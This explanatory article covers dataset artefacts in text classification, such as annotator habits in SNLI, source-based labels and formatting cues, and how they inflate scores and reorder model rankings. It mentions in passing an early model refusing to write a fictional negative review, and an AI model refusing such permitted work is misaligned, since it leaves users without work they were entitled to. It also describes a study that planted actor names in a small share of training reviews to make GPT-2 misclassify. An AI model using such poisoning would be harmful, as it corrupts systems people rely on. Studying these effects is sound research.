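# Dataset artefacts in text classification: inflated benchmark scores and unfair model comparisons

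## Benchmarks, splits and dataset artefacts

Text classification is the task of giving a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". Researchers compare classifiers by running them on a benchmark, which is a shared collection of labelled texts, and ranking them by score. A dataset artefact is a pattern in a benchmark that predicts the label because of how the data was made rather than because of the task itself. A classifier that learns the pattern can score well without being able to do the task. Some classifiers learn it more readily than others, so the ranking can be wrong as well as the scores.

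### Two classification tasks

In sentiment analysis, the input is a text such as a film review and the label is the writer's opinion, positive or negative. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a chapter of a standard textbook, point out that much of the evidence for the label is in single words, such as "great" and "awesome" in positive reviews and "pathetic" and "awful" in negative ones. But a reader also has to take account of negation, since "I didn't like this movie" is negative even though it contains the word "like".

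In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The best-known NLI dataset is the Stanford corpus SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 paid workers on a crowdsourcing site wrote its hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was certainly true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was certainly false. The workers therefore knew the label before they wrote each hypothesis. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets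 are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). The dataset contains 570,152 labelled pairs. Four more annotators judged each of some 57,000 of these pairs, and at least three of the five votes agreed in 98% of cases, so SNLI is a careful dataset by the usual standards of annotation.

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two descriptions of a task. The intensional description states the relation that should hold between input and output ("the label gives the reviewer's opinion"). The extensional description is the set of input–output pairs in the dataset. A classifier trained on the dataset gets only the pairs, so it can learn any other pattern that connects inputs with labels in them just as well as the relation the designers intended.

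### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set (or development set) to choose between settings and versions, and keep the test set for a final measurement. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, warns against consulting the test set while still making choices, because it then becomes part of training and its score is no longer an independent measure. SNLI is already divided into 550,152 pairs for training and 10,000 each for development and test, and no photo caption from its main source appears in more than one part. With smaller datasets, developers often use cross-validation. They split the data into ten portions, for example, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each portion has been the test set once.

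The usual way to decide which item goes where is by chance. The justification for this random split is statistical, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell it out. Running a model f on n test items yields its empirical error, the average penalty over those items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ the penalty for the model's answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is one minus the accuracy. It is used to estimate the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over everything the same source could supply. The estimate is sound if the test items had no influence on the model, are independent draws from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 80%, a test set of 10,000 independent items gives a score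 within 0.8 percentage points of that accuracy about 95% of the time.

That strong guarantee explains why the method has lasted. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces all of machine learning to this "one simple trick": split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank models on the rest. But the guarantee covers new items from the same distribution, which includes any patterns introduced by the way the dataset was made. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that inferring "good at judging sentiment" from "low error on these data" requires further assumptions about how well the data represent the task. Psychologists who design tests call this construct validity, and a random split does nothing to ensure it.

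### Four metrics

Accuracy is the share of items the classifier labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items marked positive that really are positive) and recall (the share of positive items that the classifier marks positive). ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at successive cut-offs down the model's ranking, each weighted by the recall gained at that step. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* computes it as Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ.

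The choice of metric matters most when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a pie company. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" has an accuracy of 99.99% and a recall of zero. Unlike ROC-AUC, average precision depends on how rare the positive class is, so the two can differ widely. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, gives a case where ROC-AUC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that average precision is not always the better measure for rare classes, although many researchers conclude that it is. Suppose a model ranks a positive item just below a negative one. Swapping them raises ROC-AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but the area under the precision-recall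 curve, which average precision estimates, rises more if the pair is near the top. Which behaviour is preferable depends on what the classifier is for.

Two models can therefore swap ranks when the metric changes, even when no artefact is involved. An artefact can raise all four scores, because each metric compares outputs with labels regardless of what in the text produced those outputs.

### Five kinds of classifier

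The simplest model in common use is a linear model on word counts. It ignores word order, gives every word a weight for each label, and adds up the weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to learn, represents each text as a list of numbers, finds the training text or texts closest to the new one, and copies their label.

A transformer is a neural network that turns each word or piece of a word into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it. Developers first train it on large amounts of unlabelled text. To fine-tune it for classification, they add a small layer on top and continue training on labelled examples, usually adjusting some of the network's weights too. For NLI, they feed in the premise and hypothesis as one sequence.

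A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally at some layer, without changing the network itself. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study of detectors for malicious prompts, Fomin (2026) trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, on activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier's input was the final-layer vector at the last word-piece of the user's message.

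Finally, one can skip training and prompt a language model with an instruction that contains the text and the possible labels, then read the label from the reply. *Masked Language Models*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, calls prompting the most common way to use a pretrained model in practice. The other four models learn from the benchmark's training set and can therefore learn its artefacts, whereas a prompted model gets no data from that set unless the prompt includes examples from it.

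### An invented artefact

Suppose someone collects 1,000 film reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and takes many of the positive ones from a fan site devoted to one actor. The actor's name appears in 190 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones. A rule that labels a review positive if it contains the name and negative otherwise would be right about those 190 positive reviews and the 490 negative reviews without the name. Its accuracy would be 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it ignores what the reviewers thought of the films.

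The artefact here is the link between name and label that the fan site produced. The cue is the name, the feature linked to the label. The shortcut is the decision rule that relies on the cue and fails where the cue no longer predicts the label. A positive review containing the name is an aligned item, since the cue points to the right label, and the 10 negative reviews containing the name are conflict items.

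If the collector splits the 1,000 reviews at random, the name will predict the label about as well in the test part as in the training part. The test part is then a matched test set, and the rule should score about 68% on it too. A second collection, from newspapers, might have the name in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews out of 1,000. This is a shifted test set, in which the cue predicts the label less well than in training. Here the name doesn't predict the label at all, so the rule's score falls to 50%. The rule's inflation is its score on the matched test set minus its score where cue and label are independent, which is 18 points in this example.

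A word can predict the label without being an artefact. "Awful" predicts a negative label because calling a film awful expresses a low opinion of it, and recognising that opinion is the task. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) defines an artefact as something that predicts the label but is irrelevant to the ability being tested. The distinction is less clear for some words, such as an actor's name. If the actor really did choose good scripts, the name would appear with praise in any representative sample of reviews. The link would then reflect a fact about films rather than how the reviews were collected, but a classifier that relied on it would still go wrong whenever a reviewer disliked one of the actor's films.

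In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones, changing only 0.3% of 24,862 training reviews. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews' sentiment, then tested it on about 10,000 other reviews, each with its original actor's name and with each planted name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the name planted in negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the name planted in positive reviews. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every test review that contained the name planted in reviews of the opposite sentiment.

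An ordinary test score would have barely shown this. With planted names in three reviews per thousand, all of them aligned, the extra correct answers raise overall accuracy by roughly 0.05 percentage points. Heavy reliance on a cue greatly inflates a score only if the cue is also common.

### Which rules a random split can tell apart

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, supply the framework that most later work uses. They treat any trained classifier as a decision rule and sort the possible rules into nested classes. Some of all conceivable rules fit the training data, and some of those also do well on new items from the same distribution. Rules that fit the training data but do poorly on these new items have overfitted, for instance by memorising individual training items. Some of the rules that do well on the new items also keep working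 when the data change in ways that should not matter. This innermost class contains the intended solution. Shortcuts are rules that do well on new items from the same distribution but fail when the data change in these ways.

Their example is a set of small pictures, each showing a star or a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two classes: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule. A simple three-layer network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

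A random split serves its original purpose of separating rules that merely fit the training data from rules that also hold up on new items of the same kind. It cannot separate the shortcut from the intended rule, because both have low expected error on the distribution from which the training and test items are drawn. A larger test set does not help, because it only estimates that error more precisely. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) notes that in the common split of 80% training and 20% test data, the shortcut is equally present in both parts.

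Position completely determines the answer in the star-and-moon case, but cues in most text datasets are less reliable. The actor's name, for example, gives at most 68% accuracy. Testing on a random split can easily distinguish a classifier that scores 68% from one that scores 90%, but it can't show how much of the 90% came from the name. A real classifier will often use both the opinions and the name, relying on the name where the opinions are unclear.

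### What makes a comparison unfair

A comparison is unfair here when the dataset favours one model for a reason unrelated to the task. Lones also discusses comparisons in which one model gets more tuning or computing power than another, which researchers can fix by treating the models alike. Equal treatment does not fix an artefact, because two models can have the same training items, test items and tuning budget, and one may still gain more from the actor's name.

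Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school exam. Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob has learned the chapter by rote. Both answer the same questions and are marked the same way, but the questions are multiple choice and test details such as how many elephants Hannibal had. Bob gets the better mark, so anyone judging by marks alone would take him for the better historian.

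Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that, if the statistical conditions hold, a benchmark shows which model has the lower error on the benchmark's own learning problem. A company that will only ever classify reviews from the same fan site and the same other sources, in the same proportions, can therefore rely on the ranking, even if a model uses an actor's name as a cue. But a claim that one method is better than another at sentiment analysis or inference is about the intensional task, and the score supports it only to the extent that the models got their answers right by doing that task.

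## How artefacts get into a dataset and into both splits

Artefacts are usually a side effect of practical decisions about where to find texts or how to get labels for them. The five common routes are the writing habits of annotators, classes collected from different sources, classes built artificially, text written by language models, and duplicates. A dataset can have artefacts from several of these at once.

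### Writing habits of annotators

SNLI's workers wrote every hypothesis to fit a given label, and so did the workers for MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from many genres. Someone who has to write hundreds of certainly false sentences soon finds a formula, such as adding "not" or putting everyone in the picture to sleep. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for such formulas by calculating the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

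PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count so that a rare word would not top the list because of a few chance co-occurrences.

The highest-ranked words closely fit the instructions. Entailed hypotheses contain general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably wrote in place of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral hypotheses use words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" to add details that the premise leaves open. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "never", but also "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Some of these habits may come from SNLI's instructions,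 whose example about two dogs contains "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have produced many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

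To measure how well these cues together predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. Such a model is called a partial-input baseline. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

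The 67% result comes from many cues that each contribute a little, not from any single word. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, examined 133,629 hypotheses, a third of SNLI's training data. "Nobody" occurred 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labelled contradiction. But each of these cues is rare, and a word-count model restricted to SNLI's ten most informative words barely beats always predicting the most common label.

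Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into those that fastText had classified correctly ("easy") and those it had not ("hard"). Three leading NLI models of the time scored 92–93% on SNLI's easy items and 69–73% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but it doesn't measure inflation precisely, because the items fastText got wrong may also be difficult for other reasons.

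### Classes collected from different sources

Checking articles one by one is slow, so makers of misinformation corpora often label each publisher and apply that label to all its articles. Others take each class from a different source. In both cases, anything that identifies the source also predicts the label, such as a house style, a frequent topic or a line that the site adds to every page. Misinformation corpora are the standard example, including ISOT, audited in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), and the NELA series.

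The 2019 edition of NELA, described in *NELA-GT-2019* (2020), has about 1.2 million articles from 260 sources. Labels are assigned to whole sources, so each article takes its source's label. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a straightforward *Daily Mail* report on a lawsuit against the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen, which counts as unreliable because the *Daily Mail* does.

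Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer, on the 2018 edition, and it scored 96.9% on a random split. They then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that "reliable" meant only that an article came from one arbitrary group of sites. Nothing about reliability could help with this task, yet RoBERTa scored 95.0%. This result alone shows only that the articles contain enough information to identify their sites. But with the true labels, accuracy on sites that were not in the training data averaged only 80.4%, ranging from below 60% to above 90% depending on which sites were held out. Together, the two results make it likely that recognising sites contributed heavily to the original 96.9%.

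Selecting which articles to include can also introduce artefacts, even if each article is then labelled separately. FakeNewsNet takes its labels from fact-checking websites, and fact-checkers choose what to check. Many of its unreliable articles have clickbait titles about celebrities, so a linear model trained on the words of the titles gives "brad", "pitt" and "jenner" high weights for "unreliable". Zhou and colleagues got about 78% accuracy from that model, compared with 81% from a transformer that also used the article text. The problem is fairly widespread. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words of each dataset it surveyed, excluding function words, and flagged twelve datasets in which these words predict the label too well.

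Sometimes the classes differ in how their texts were processed rather than in what they say. Datasets for detecting machine-generated text often pair abstracts from the preprint server arXiv with abstracts written by language models. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that the human abstracts in several of these datasets still had the line breaks and spacing of their source files, while the machine-written ones had come from an API as clean text. In the arXiv part of the dataset for SemEval-2024, a research competition, every human abstract contains a double space, as do 2.0% of the machine-written ones. The rule "human if there is a double space" is 99% accurate. In IDMGSP, another dataset they studied, the pattern is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine-written introductions and none of the human ones. The cue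 therefore reflects how each team handled its files rather than a general difference between human and machine writing.

Scanned documents have a similar problem. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting document pages into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92% of the pages have identification codes from the litigation on them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) trained a classifier on features of these codes alone. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. A leading model lost 11 points when they removed the codes from the pages.

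### Artificially built classes

In fact verification, a classifier reads a claim with some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither ("not enough information", or NEI). A dataset maker can point to a passage that supports or refutes a claim, but no such passage exists for an NEI claim, so the maker has to construct evidence that does neither.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested how much it matters how NEI (not enough information) items are constructed. They made five versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, that differed only in the evidence for these items. One version used a fixed placeholder about two words long, and another used a passage on an unrelated subject. The harder versions used passages that shared many words with the claim, or came from a paper cited for it, but did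 not settle whether the claim was true.

A transformer trained on the placeholder version learned to recognise the placeholder. Its F1 for NEI was 1.000 when the test items used the same placeholder and 0.000 on the two harder versions. The same thing happened with three different transformers in five training runs each. On 54 difficult items that human annotators had confirmed as NEI, the model never chose that label and gave it an average probability of 1.3%.

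Qiu and colleagues chose the placeholder to be an easy probe, so these scores do not measure any published benchmark. Unrelated passages are a less extreme construction, but a model trained on them also learns a wrong rule, that off-topic evidence means NEI. Such a model recognised 22% of the 54 difficult items. Training on a mixture of all five versions raised this to 92%.

Training can also cause the failure. When Qiu and colleagues prompted the language model Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning, it recognised 96% of the difficult items, partly because it chose NEI too often in general. After fine-tuning on the placeholder version, it recognised 1%.

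Dataset makers who want clean labels have a reason to prefer easy constructions such as placeholders, even though these leave the strongest cue. When annotators checked 250 of the harder NEI candidates, they found that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 10.8% of them. A placeholder never causes that kind of label error.

### Text written by language models

Language models are cheaper than crowdworkers, but their writing also has recurring patterns. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. A BERT classifier trained on the hypotheses alone scored 86% on Mistral's data, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI.

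The models were much more repetitive than the workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), an earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak report that more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". For each of the three models, a classifier that counted just ten words labelled over 60% of the hypotheses correctly without the premises. Some cues came directly from the prompt. Its example of a neutral hypothesis contained "someone", and all of the roughly 4,000 Llama hypotheses with that word are neutral.

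Crowd workers and language models leave some of the same cues in the text they write. BERT trained on the hypotheses in SNLI, which crowd workers wrote, scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than its score on SNLI's own. Replacing the workers with GPT-4 strengthened many of the existing cues.

Collections of model output can also include text that was never part of the requested document. DetectRL, a benchmark for detecting machine-generated text, contains 14,000 texts from each of four language models. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) used simple pattern searches and found such text in 98.5% of the outputs from Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model. The model began 94.7% of its texts with "Here is..." or a similar phrase, and another 448 texts contained refusals, such as an apology for not writing a fictional negative review.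 ChatGPT's texts had only 287 matches in total.

Dingfelder and Riess trained a RoBERTa detector on the Claude data, and it classified 99.9% of ordinary test texts correctly. When they put "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human-written texts, it recognised only 12.1% of them as human. After they removed such patterns from the training data and retrained the detector, it recognised 97.1%.

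However, cleaning did not make the detector better at other kinds of text. A detector trained on arXiv abstracts and tested on other domains and language models had a ROC-AUC of 0.878 with the original training data and about 0.85 with the cleaned data. The detector trained on the original data had evidently learned other signs of machine writing as well as the stock openings. The attack shows that it would follow the cue when present, but not that it depended on the cue for every answer.

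### Duplicates and near duplicates

If a test item has a copy in the training set, a model can label it correctly by remembering the copy. The cue is the text itself, so it is different for every pair. Larson and Leach estimate that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a duplicate or near duplicate in training. The rate for the validation set is nearly the same, which suggests that the copies were already in the collection before anyone split it. One duplicated page reads only "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE". Larson, Lim and Leach (2023) point out in *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* that most copies of this page have the label "advertisement", and that a model trained on the dataset classifies it as an advertisement.

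Dataset makers sometimes create the copies themselves. To enlarge a rare class, they often add reworded versions of its texts, which is known as augmentation. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) examines a file of about 262,000 posts, of which 149,195 are originals. For the rarest class, the training set has 350 original posts and 24,333 reworded ones, about 70 for each original. If someone splits the whole file at random, nearly every test post in that class will have another version of the same text in the training set. A search for near-identical wording finds only some of these versions, because many differ too much from the original. Rewording is also a cue to a post's class in this file, since the largest class has no reworded posts.

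How much duplicates raise a score depends on the dataset. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) measures the effect in social-media posts by deleting the copies from the training set and leaving the test set unchanged. Correcting other faults at the same time can hide this effect in the overall score. When Larson and Leach corrected all of RVL-CDIP's faults together, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher. About 10.5% of the original labels were wrong, and correcting them presumably raised scores more than removing the duplicates and codes lowered them.

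### Why a random split copies the artefact

A random split keeps these cues in both parts, just as it kept the actor's name in the invented film reviews. A random tenth of the 133,629 hypotheses that Proebsting and Poliak counted would contain "Nobody" about 59 times, and 93% of those uses would be in contradictions, give or take about 3 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to celebrity names, double spaces, placeholders and stock openings.

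Randomly splitting a dataset that contains duplicates puts copies of some items in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the dataset goes into training, a test item with one other copy in the dataset has an 80% chance of having that copy in the training set. With k other copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.2ᵏ, or 99.2% for three copies. A new random split will have different overlapping items, but about the same number of them.

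Some splits that are stricter than random also preserve artefacts. SNLI's split puts each photo caption in only one part, but the workers followed the same instructions throughout, so their habits appear in every part. MultiNLI's second test set uses genres that are missing from the training data, yet the fastText model that saw only hypotheses scored 52.3% on it, hardly less than the 53.9% it scored on familiar genres. To stop a cue from working, a split has to separate examples by whatever produced the cue, which here was the writing procedure.

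### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more data removes coincidences but not artefacts. If four of the five reviews that mention an actor are positive, the pattern will probably disappear in a larger sample. An artefact persists because its cause also affects new data, so each new batch contains it in about the same proportion. A larger training set then only gives the model a more precise estimate of how well the cue predicts the label. SNLI was far larger than earlier NLI datasets, but its size did not reduce the proportion of artefacts caused by its workers' habits.

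New editions of a dataset can also inherit its artefacts. The arXiv data that Voznyuk and Grabovoy studied passed from the M4 dataset to SemEval-2024 and then to the COLING-2025 competition, which added texts from newer language models. The difference in double spaces had disappeared by then, but 90.6% of the human abstracts still had line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine-written ones. Adding a different kind of data can help, as the mixture of NEI constructions did, because a model can no longer fit the training set using the old cue alone.

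### Why reading single items does not reveal an artefact

Quality checks usually test whether each item has the right label, so an artefact can pass them. For example, "Nobody is in the pool" does contradict "A boy is in a large pool", so a reader has no reason to object to the label. Artefacts are a fault in the distribution of examples and, as Gururangan and colleagues note, do not make any particular example incorrect. Finding them requires comparing how often a word occurs with each label, and a single item adds only one count to that comparison.

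Model-written NLI data can have accurate labels and still contain strong artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with slightly more of GPT-4's labels (94.3%) than SNLI's (92.7%). Yet a classifier could get 96% on GPT-4's dataset without reading the premises.

Reading the texts catches some artefacts. Dingfelder and Riess first noticed DetectRL's stock openings this way. But a single text that begins with "Here is..." could be a stray error, so they had to count to learn that the pattern covered almost all of Claude's texts and almost none of ChatGPT's. A double space is easy to overlook even when reading carefully.

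Selection alone can create an artefact. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) selected items from existing misinformation benchmarks so that sentiment went with one label in the training set and the other in the test set. One benchmark was Pheme, a collection of rumours in which true and false items have a similar mix of positive and negative sentiment. With Pheme's texts and labels unchanged, DeBERTa, a transformer, scored 31.0% under this arrangement, compared with 89.7% when they drew a training set of the same size at random. The effect varied widely between benchmarks, and the score even rose on a few.

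Deleting suspicious items can have the same result. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and so become a cue for "not a contradiction".

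## How a shared artefact inflates scores and changes the order of models

How much an artefact distorts a ranking depends on how often the cue points to the right label in the test set and how much each model's accuracy drops when the cue points to the wrong one. A short formula relates these two quantities and gives the point at which the weaker model outscores the better one.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

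When a task has two labels and a cue has two values, every test item is either an aligned item or a conflict item. In the invented collection of 1,000 film reviews, the 190 positive reviews with the actor's name and the 490 negative reviews without it are aligned items, and the other 320 are conflict items.

Let a be the share of aligned items in a test set. A model's correct answers are those it gives on aligned items plus those it gives on conflict items, so dividing by the number of items gives

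accuracy = a × (accuracy on aligned items) + (1 − a) × (accuracy on conflict items)

This follows from counting, so it holds for any model. A rule that uses only the cue gets every aligned item right and every conflict item wrong, so its accuracy equals a (68% in the film reviews). A model that is equally accurate on both kinds of item gets the same score for any value of a.

If the two labels are equally common, cue and label are independent exactly when a = 0.5. To see why, suppose the name appears in a fraction p of positive reviews and a fraction q of negative ones. Then a = ½p + ½(1 − q), which equals ½ only if p = q, meaning that the name is as common in one class as in the other. Subtracting a model's score at a = 0.5 from its score on the matched test set gives

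inflation = (a − 0.5) × (accuracy on aligned items − accuracy on conflict items)

The first factor depends on the dataset and is the same for every model. The second is the model's gap between aligned and conflict items. When models tested on the same items have different gaps, their scores are inflated by different amounts.

### Two models that swap places

Suppose model S relies heavily on the cue and gets 98% of aligned items right but only 20% of conflict items. Model D relies on it much less and gets 84% of aligned items and 72% of conflict items right. Their scores vary with the share of aligned items as follows.

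| Share of aligned items (a) | Model S | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 78.0% |
| 0.6 | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| 0.7 | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| 0.9 | 90.2% | 82.8% |

On a benchmark with a = 0.8, S leads D by 0.8 points. When the cue and label are independent, D leads S by 19 points. The order changes because the artefact at a = 0.8 inflates S's score by 23.4 points and D's by 3.6.

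S leads by 14 points on aligned items, and D leads by 52 points on conflict items. If a is the share of aligned items, their overall scores are equal when 0.14a = 0.52(1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.79. The same two models therefore change order depending on the benchmark's share of aligned items, with S first above 0.79 and D first below it.

Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, describe the same problem with a model X that solves all the easy questions and a model Y that solves some hard ones but fewer questions overall. When they gave harder items more weight, eight of ten sentiment classifiers changed rank. The order of two models can change with a only if each model is better on one kind of item. If one model is better on both kinds, it stays ahead at every value of a, but its measured lead can still be wrong.

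The NLI results of Gururangan and colleagues show such a distorted lead. Their "easy" items, which a classifier could label from the hypothesis alone, correspond to aligned items, and their "hard" items to conflict items. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, 53.9% of items were easy. DIIN, the strongest of the three models they retested, scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones. Weighting these scores by the shares of easy and hard items gives 76.8%, close to DIIN's actual overall score of 77.0%. DAM, the weakest model, scored 85.3% on easy items and 55.8% on hard ones.

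DIIN's lead over DAM was therefore 2.3 points on easy items, 8.3 on hard ones and 5.0 on the full test set. When three labels are equally common, a cue that is independent of the label points to the correct label only a third of the time. If easy items had a third of the weight, DIIN's lead would be 6.3 points. This figure is rough because the division into easy and hard items is imprecise, but it suggests that the benchmark understated DIIN's advantage.

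### Equal and unequal inflation

If every model has the same gap between aligned and conflict items, an artefact raises all scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking intact. Contamination, the leakage of test items into a model's training data, seems to have nearly this effect. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared how 47 public language models answered 3,691 benchmark questions with how they answered paraphrases of those questions. A model that had memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase.

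The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect unequal contamination, since a model deliberately trained on test questions from a mathematics benchmark fell 17 places on that benchmark. In a simulation, Xiao and Cheng raised the accuracy of half the models on half the questions. The correlation fell below 0.97 only when the increase reached about 16 percentage points.

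This finding is less reassuring about artefacts, partly because a correlation across 47 models of very different ability is weak evidence about the order of models at the top of a leaderboard, where leads are small. On the document benchmark RVL-CDIP, successive generations of LayoutLM, a transformer that also uses the position of words on the page, differ by 0.19 to 0.82 points, so a difference in inflation of less than one point would be enough to reorder them. Larson and Leach found that each of the dataset's defects changes accuracy by several points, and they conclude that the benchmark can't show which of the top models is more accurate.

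Models can also differ in whether they can detect a cue at all. A transformer uses a tokenizer, a program that first splits text into words and pieces of words. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, while DeBERTa-v3's discards them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models to detect machine-written abstracts in the arXiv datasets where line breaks and double spaces reveal which ones are human-written. On the M4 dataset, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.996, and DeBERTa had 0.687.

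Both models had the same training and test documents, but only RoBERTa could use the formatting differences, because DeBERTa's tokenizer removed them. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting before training, DeBERTa's input stayed the same, while RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell by an average of 0.225 across the three arXiv datasets. By these figures, RoBERTa's average lead shrinks from 0.27 to about 0.05. RoBERTa may well be the better detector, but most of its apparent advantage came from how it processes white space.

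### Why a larger test set does not help

If the two models' errors are unrelated within each kind of item, the 95% confidence interval for S's lead over D with 10,000 test items at a = 0.8 is 0.8 ± 1.0 points, which includes zero. With 100,000 items it narrows to 0.8 ± 0.3, and a researcher would report that S is significantly better, even though S would be 19 points worse than D without the cue.

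The statistics correctly measure S's lead, but only for further items with the same share of aligned ones. Paired significance tests have the same limit. McNemar's test, the usual choice for comparing two classifiers, uses only the items that exactly one of them gets right and checks whether one model gets more of these right than chance would explain. S gets more of them right when the benchmark has many aligned items.

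All the real articles in the misinformation corpus ISOT come from one news agency, and the fake ones come from other publishers. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* tested linear classifiers on 7,766 of these articles. The selected model had an F1 of 0.991, with a 95% interval from 0.988 to 0.993. By McNemar's test, so large a difference from logistic regression would arise by chance about 3 times in a trillion. As the audit acknowledges, neither the interval nor the test takes account of how the collectors built the corpus.

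Choosing models on a validation set from the same random split makes the problem worse, because it favours S before anyone has seen the test results. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) criticise robustness studies for this practice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. A study that keeps only the models with the highest matched scores discards models like D, so it cannot show that lower matched accuracy sometimes goes with higher accuracy elsewhere.

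### The same result in terms of information

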